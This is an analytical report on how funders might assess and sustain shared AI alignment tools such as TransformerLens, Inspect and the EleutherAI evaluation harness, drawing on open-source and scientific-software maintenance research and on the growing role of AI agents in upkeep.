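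The measure is also relative, so if all 15 alignment tools in a ranking were badly neglected, some would still come out as overproduced. With so few tools, a funder might as well look at each one directly.

### A scorecard for three alignment tools

A funder could get a good first impression of a tool from five facts: how many projects depend on it, how many people actively maintain it, how quickly they respond, when they last made a release, and how many months of funding they have left. The table gives the public figures for TransformerLens, Inspect and the EleutherAI harness, with downloads for comparison.

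| | TransformerLens | Inspect | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | Over 500 public repositories (2025) | No total; they include METR's platform and Inspect Evals | No total; most users run it directly |
| Downloads a week | About 20,000 | 0.9 to 3.3 million | About 390,000 |
| Active maintainers | Two named, one of them leading | Staff at AISI and Meridian; no total | No total; one person made a third of the August 2025 changes |
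| Response time | About a week | No figure | No figure; 628 open items in September 2025 |
| Latest listed release | Version 3.0, out by 17 April 2026 | 26 September 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Months of funding left | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The response time for TransformerLens comes from SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg*, which also lists 36 pull requests in 30 days. The weekly download figures come from DepScope's *lm-eval* and its pages on the other two tools. The lower figure for Inspect comes from Pepy.

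A month without a release would be a worrying sign for Inspect but normal for the harness. Inspect's developers went from version 0.3.128 to 0.3.271 in just under 13 months, or about one version every three days, according to ecosyste.ms and the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) shows no stable release of the harness since May, but its developers have published a preview of version 0.5. They are working on it in a separate branch, according to EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models*. The Maintained check counts commits only on the main branch, so it would miss this work.

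Response times can also mislead. In April 2024, his first month in charge of TransformerLens, Meyer dealt with every open pull request, many of which had waited a long time. If they had waited six months on average, the average time to close a pull request that month would also have been six months, the worst in the library's history, even though the queue had been cleared. The share of new pull requests that get a reply within two weeks is a better measure.

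On these figures, TransformerLens and the harness deserve a closer look before Inspect. TransformerLens depends mainly on one person, and its last known funding ran to the end of 2025. The harness has a long backlog and relied heavily on one developer. Inspect seems to be in the best condition, and its main risk is that AISI might withdraw. The last row matters most to a funder, but it's empty, so the next step is to ask the maintainers.

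An automated rating would have led to a different conclusion. DepScope gives Inspect 84 out of 100, the harness 81 and TransformerLens 75, and labels all three "safe to use". All three get full marks for maintenance and security. The nine-point gap between Inspect and TransformerLens comes entirely from popularity and a category called community, where TransformerLens gets zero out of 15. TransformerLens has an active Slack group and outside contributors, so the zero may stand for missing data. *the mismeasure of open source* calls recording missing data as zero the most consequential mistake in such ratings. It adds that the ratings usually look for donation buttons and miss salaries, which would make a tool like Inspect seem unfunded.

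### Counting papers instead of downloads

The number of papers that use a research tool may be a better measure of its importance than downloads, because the tool matters for the research people do with it. Automated systems can install a library thousands of times without producing a result, and a researcher may need only one install for a whole paper. Counting papers also helps estimate how much research an error in the tool could affect. If 40 papers report GPQA scores from the harness, a fault in its GPQA code could affect all 40 sets of results.

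The TransformerLens project lists eight pieces of research that used the library, including the paper behind tuned-lens. The list is a selection and its dated entries stop in 2023, so it greatly understates the total. Counting citations would find more, but researchers often forget to cite software. Someone could instead search papers and their published code for the line that loads the library. An AI model could do most of this reading and separate papers that used the tool from those that only mention it.

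Paper counts lag behind use by a year or more, and they miss private work, such as a company's tests of a model before release. This matters more for Inspect than for TransformerLens. A widely used tool may also have a famous author but not good code, as with the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied. Paper counts therefore measure only a tool's importance, and a funder has to check its condition separately.

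### Gaming and prediction

Once a measure affects who gets money, people have a reason to inflate it. *the mismeasure of open source* cites research that found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. Activity is even easier to fake. Update bots can keep a repository looking busy for years after the last person has left, and an AI agent can make regular commits under a maintainer's name. Some of those commits may be useful upkeep, but they don't show that anyone is there to make decisions. A developer can also split one package into 40, which multiplies its apparent dependents.

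OpenSSF writes that Scorecard isn't meant to suit every project. A funder can use such scores to decide which tools to examine, but should base the funding decision on evidence that is harder to fake. For example, someone could run the tool on a model released last month, or read ten recent replies to users.

Researchers can predict activity scores fairly well. Tsakpinis and colleagues used data from 2021 to 2023 on 3,220 repositories behind important Python packages to predict whether each one's Maintained score would be low, moderate or high one to six months later. They were right about 95% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common level. Simple statistical methods did as well as a neural network.

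This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score covers 90 days and two-thirds of the data for next month's score is already available. Many projects also stay at the same level for a long time, so forecasting no change would probably do well too. Predicting the size of a change was much harder. Accuracy reached at most 69%, compared with 63% for always guessing the most common value.

Activity also gives little warning of the events that funders most want to predict. Xz had a new and productive contributor in the two years before the backdoor, so its activity would have looked healthy. A 2015 census of important software had given xz a risk score of 6 out of 13, ranking it 254th. Meyer needed to step back from TransformerLens in the middle of a busy redesign.

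*Funding Open Source Sustainability at CHAOSScon and FOSDEM* (Dawn Foster, 2026) reports that speakers at the FOSDEM conference called maintainers' health "a critical blind spot" in funding decisions. Funders can't tell from public data whether a maintainer is exhausted or about to change jobs, so they have to ask. They are more likely to get an honest answer if the maintainer won't lose the grant for admitting to a problem.

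## Where the comparison with open-source software fails

Most research on open-source maintenance covers software that has far more users than any alignment tool and that its developers were willing to publish in full. Some lessons from this research therefore apply only weakly to alignment tools. If AI agents do much of the maintenance, more of these lessons may become less useful for both open-source software and alignment tools.

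### Fewer users

An alignment tool has hundreds or perhaps thousands of users, most of them specialists. If one user in 1,000 is willing and able to become a maintainer, a program with a million users has about 1,000 candidates, but a tool with 500 users has a 61% chance of having none. Few companies lose money when the tool breaks, so its maintainers can't expect the kind of help OpenSSL got after Heartbleed.

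The work is also harder to learn. In *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem*, Sun, Patil and colleagues (2024) studied Astropy, a family of Python packages that astronomers use for tasks such as converting coordinates. One core contributor told them that newcomers need at least six months before they can do anything at an expert level. Newcomers to an interpretability library may need as long, because they have to understand both the software and the models to repair it.

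People still maintain what they use, though. Of 80 former Astropy contributors in the survey, 53 had contributed as part of their own research, studies or hobbies. A small group also has an advantage, because in Diekmann's model each user is more likely to act when there are fewer other users. A few hundred researchers who attend the same workshops can also agree on who will do a job. Maintainers of alignment tools should still recruit from their heaviest users, but they will probably have to ask particular people instead of waiting for volunteers.

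### Shorter lives

Tools for testing whether machine-learning models withstand attacks and unusual inputs closely resemble alignment tools. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 of them in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. On 21 January 2026, only five had received a commit in the previous 180 days, 22 had not, and the owner of the other one had archived it. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a well-known library with more than 6,400 stars.

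The median tool became inactive after about 3.4 years. The paper also gives a median of 2.9 years, which is 180 days shorter, so it probably measures the time to the last commit, while the longer figure includes the six months without commits that followed. Some inactive tools may still work, and 28 is a small sample. Much of the recorded maintenance dealt with changing APIs, deprecations and compatibility, as it does in the EleutherAI harness, so the lessons from open source about what maintenance involves still apply well.

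The assumption that a project should survive holds up less well. Suppose 40 teams use a library, each gains $3,000 a year from its upkeep, and half of them move to newer tools every year. Upkeep costs $60,000 a year and is worth $120,000 in the first year, $60,000 in the second and $30,000 in the third, so the maintainer should plan to stop after two years. A final release costs far less than a rescue, and it can pin the dependencies, include a container for people who need to repeat old experiments, and recommend a replacement.

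General tools stay active longer than specific ones. Over a 15-year window, scientific infrastructure stayed active for an average of 7.4 years, compared with 3.9 years for code written for a single publication, according to *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.7 years. A funder might therefore plan for an evaluation harness to outlast most of the evaluations in it.

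### Data that should stay private

Developers can publish code for strangers to check with little downside, but publishing a benchmark can ruin it if the questions end up in models' training data. Some evaluation data is also dangerous to release, such as detailed answers to questions about making a virus spread more easily.

Software developers have begun to face a milder version of this problem. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) describes how the drawing-software project tldraw suggested moving its tests to a private repository because a competitor's AI agents could use them to rebuild the product. Its developer later said this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. But an agent can use a good test suite as a target, much as a model developer can use a published benchmark.

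Users can't fork a benchmark whose questions are secret, so it may disappear if the only organisation with the questions closes. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of closing in a given year and a 2% chance of leaking the data, independently of the others.

| Holders | Chance that all of them close | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |

A second holder is well worth the added risk for an ordinary secret test, but a third probably isn't. For dangerous data, a leak may be so much worse than a loss that one holder is best. The steward can still publish the code and a few harmless examples. It can also pay outside experts to check the answers, since the public can't find mistakes in them the way it did with MMLU.

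### Independence from AI companies

In most open-source projects, a large user with its own engineers is an ideal sponsor. *The Astropy Project* (Price-Whelan, Lim et al., 2022) reports that the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates the James Webb Space Telescope, has employed 50–60% of the software engineers who contributed to Astropy's main package. Astronomers have little reason to object, because Astropy isn't used to rate telescopes. If an AI company supplied half the engineers for an evaluation harness, those engineers would help decide how to score their employer's models.

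This objection is much weaker for an interpretability library. Anyone can compare the library's output with the original model's, and a company gains little from biasing it. An AI company's engineers could maintain TransformerLens with few conflicts of interest, but an evaluation tool needs maintainers who are more independent of AI companies.

A neutral host, the usual remedy in open source, still helps. Astropy receives its grants through NumFOCUS so that no single astronomy institution controls them, and Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs for a similar reason. If the host needs money from the companies whose models it tests, those companies could pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, with no say over which tools the fund supports.

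### A bill that one funder could pay

Suppose alignment researchers rely on 30 shared tools that need an average of $150,000 a year each. That totals $4.5 million, or 0.6–1% of AI safety philanthropy according to Coefficient Giving's figures. One large funder could pay all of it. That would avoid most of the free-rider problem, because a funder that cares about the whole field counts the benefit to every user. The lessons about collecting small sums from many people therefore matter less here.

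The lessons about losing a sponsor matter more. OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up messy data, is one example. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) reports that its developer's contract ended on 28 February 2026, after the grant that funded it ended in December. A $25,000 donation will support the project through the year, but a general-purpose developer costs $140,000–160,000. OpenRefine's advisers found that funders prefer defined technical work to long-term stewardship, and *Funding Opportunities 2025* adds that many now want AI "breakthroughs".

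A sole funder can reduce the danger by paying a year ahead and leaving the money with the tool's fiscal sponsor. For the 30 tools, this would require a one-time reserve of another $4.5 million.

### How long scientific software lasts

Scientific software is a closer comparison than curl because it has specialist users, and its authors often depend on grants and leave when they graduate. Biologists have studied its survival in the most detail.

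Kern, Fehlmann and Keller tested 2,396 online tools for *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* (2020). About 90% of those published in 2019 and 2020 were reachable, but only about half of those from 2010. For *Sustainable software development in science* (2025), Schreiber, Czauderna and colleagues revisited 174 tools for studying biological networks, which some of the team had catalogued in 2009. After 15 years, 28% still had support or showed no clear sign of having lost it, and 51% had disappeared. That 51% includes 36 tools that had already gone by 2009. Of the 138 available then, 53 (38%) had since disappeared.

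The developers' jobs help explain these losses. *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology* (Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey answered by 274 authors of such services. Of these, 78% said that only students and researchers without permanent posts had developed their service.

Most alignment tools are on GitHub, which helps them avoid one common cause of loss, dead links. Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, checked 36,702 links in computational biology papers. About 98% of the GitHub links worked, compared with 70% of links to sites that don't specialise in code. Papers with GitHub links tend to be newer, which probably explains part of the gap. They also tested 98 tools and could not install 28% of them within two hours. For alignment tools, code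 that no longer runs is a bigger worry than dead links.

Some failures take little effort to reverse. Kern and colleagues emailed the developers of 47 recent tools that had been offline for two weeks. Fourteen tools were working again a day later, and 51% eventually came back. This took 96 emails, or about four for each restored tool. Someone could do the same for alignment tools by running each one every month and emailing the maintainer when it fails. This works best while the developer still remembers the code.

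*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* is more encouraging. It compared 18,247 scientific projects with similar non-scientific ones and found that the scientific projects had an 8% lower risk of abandonment. But it left out small and barely active repositories, while the biologists counted nearly anything that had appeared in a paper. The results are consistent if scientific software that attracts a real development effort lasts fairly well and much of the rest doesn't. Projects with government staff among their core developers also had a lower risk, which is a mildly good sign for Inspect.

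### How Astropy found maintainers and money

Astropy began in 2011. Five years later most astronomers used it, but it was still "effectively unfunded", according to *The Astropy Problem* (2016). In 2019 the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave it about $900,000 over three years, and NASA later gave about $600,000. Part of the Moore grant went towards the formal governance rules Astropy needed before it could receive US federal money, according to NumFOCUS's *astropy receives 900k grant from moore foundation*.

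Before its first large grant, Astropy relied on volunteers and on people whose employers let them work on it. Most alignment tools can't go eight years without one. The median robustness tool would have been inactive for more than four of those years.

Money didn't solve everything either. Price-Whelan and colleagues write that the project needed long-term positions more than short contracts, and engineers who understood astronomy. In 2022 a single contributor still maintained the component that reads astronomy's standard file format. An alignment project would have similar trouble, since AI companies want to hire the same engineers.

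In Sun and colleagues' survey, 53 of the 80 former contributors had stopped because their job or research had changed. New people replaced those who left, and the number of very active contributors stayed roughly steady over a decade. Between 2018 and 2021, 44 of Astropy's 234 contributors made 90% of the commits. A project can survive constant turnover if its users keep supplying new contributors, but that is harder with 500 users.

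Astropy now divides its money through public requests, which members discuss and two committees compare with a long-term plan. Price-Whelan (2026), in *Cycle 5 funding wrap-up & closing thoughts*, reports that it allocated $270,041.50 for 2026 and had to turn down good proposals. It also lacked a good way to fund important jobs that nobody had proposed to do. One neglected job was maintaining the nightly benchmarks, which had broken by October 2025. Lim (2025), in *Astropy Nightly Benchmark*, very roughly estimated that the machines to run them would cost $100–300 a month. An alignment fund that uses open applications should reserve some money to hire people for such jobs.

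### What AI agents already do

In June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, by GitHub's count in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Agents also review pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes "closed-loop review", in which one agent contributes code and another reviews it, sometimes with a person involved.

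Agents also find real faults in large numbers. The security company Trail of Bits has used AI to report 2,036 possible bugs in 70 codebases. It lists 1,357 as confirmed. The projects have merged fixes for 466, and another 213 fixes are waiting for a decision. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

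Acceptance rates are a poor guide to the quality of this work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these attempts, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among the most welcoming projects, 97% of the merged fixes by OpenAI's Codex had no third-party review. Some projects may attract better pull requests, but a merge there mostly shows that the project trusts agents. Projects that no longer accept any pull requests don't appear in such data.

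### Could upkeep become nearly free?

Upkeep is most likely to become nearly free where a program can check the result. For example, a program can test a new TransformerLens adapter by comparing its output with the original model's, which it should match. Larson hopes eventually to automate adapters completely. Agents could also adapt a harness to a changed API, convert old datasets, or apply one update to 30 evaluations overnight. Upkeep wouldn't have to stop when a maintainer got bored or graduated, and somebody could set agents to work on a tool that people had abandoned years ago.

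Other jobs need someone to make a decision. Within minutes, an agent could have fixed the fault that corrupted the harness's GPQA answers. But someone would still have to decide whether to give the test a new version number, whether to rerun old models and which authors to warn. Someone would also have to answer for the change if it turned out to be wrong. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) argues that agents make coordination the scarce resource, because a project still has to choose which problems matter and which changes to accept.

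Some evidence suggests that reviewing has become the bottleneck. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work, compared organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, the company found that median time in review rose by 441.5% and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Other things may have changed between those periods, and company teams differ from volunteer projects. But Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, describes the same problem from inside Django, an open-source project.

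How much time agents save maintainers depends on how much reviewing they can take over. Suppose a library needs 20 days of a maintainer's time each month: 12 to write fixes, five to review other people's changes and three to make decisions and answer users.

| What agents do | Maintainer's days a month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Cut the time for writing fixes by 90% | 9.2 |
| The same, but also double the changes to review | 14.2 |
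| The same, and do 90% of the reviewing | 5.2 |

The last row is plausible for adapters and other work with a reliable automatic check, and better models will make it plausible for more kinds of work. Even then, the tool needs a person for about a day a week. Funders could therefore spend less on programming and more on good tests, computing and a steward with the authority to make decisions.

If an agent built on a company's model approves changes to the evaluation harness that scores that model, the company in effect gains some control over how its model is scored. Using reviewers built on several companies' models would help, and so would leaving changes to the scoring rules to a person with no stake in the results.

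### If teams stop sharing

Agents could also make shared tools unnecessary. Bleasel describes an employee of the database company Neon who rebuilt its web console in about half a day for around $100. If a research team can generate its own harness as cheaply, it doesn't have to wait for a maintainer or persuade anyone to accept a change. The team that benefits also pays, so there is no free-rider problem. At that price, harnesses for 200 teams would cost $20,000, as much as two months of upkeep for the shared library in the earlier example.

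A private copy can still depend on shared work. Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, under the name vinext. In vinext's first week, the company behind Next.js reported seven vulnerabilities in it, and a security firm found 24. Cloudflare has since released version 1.0 and has agents follow changes to Next.js every day, so vinext still relies on the people who develop the original, as Bleasel points out.

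For research, the greater harm is that results become harder to compare. Suppose any newly written harness has a 5% chance of a silent scoring fault. If 200 teams each write their own, about ten get wrong scores, each in a different way, and no other users can notice the fault. If they all share one harness, there is a 5% chance that all 200 get wrong scores, which is also ten teams on average. But any of the 200 might find the fault, and one repair would then fix it for everyone.

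Private harnesses do have one scientific advantage. If two teams build theirs separately and get different scores from the same answers, at least one harness is wrong. The teams will notice this only if they compare scores.

Bleasel's examples are of general software, so they are weak evidence that researchers will stop sharing. If researchers do stop, the most useful things to keep sharing are the test questions, the exact scoring rules and a set of model answers with their correct scores. Someone would still have to maintain these, but they change less often than code. A team that generates its own harness could run it on the model answers and see within minutes whether its scores match everyone else's.
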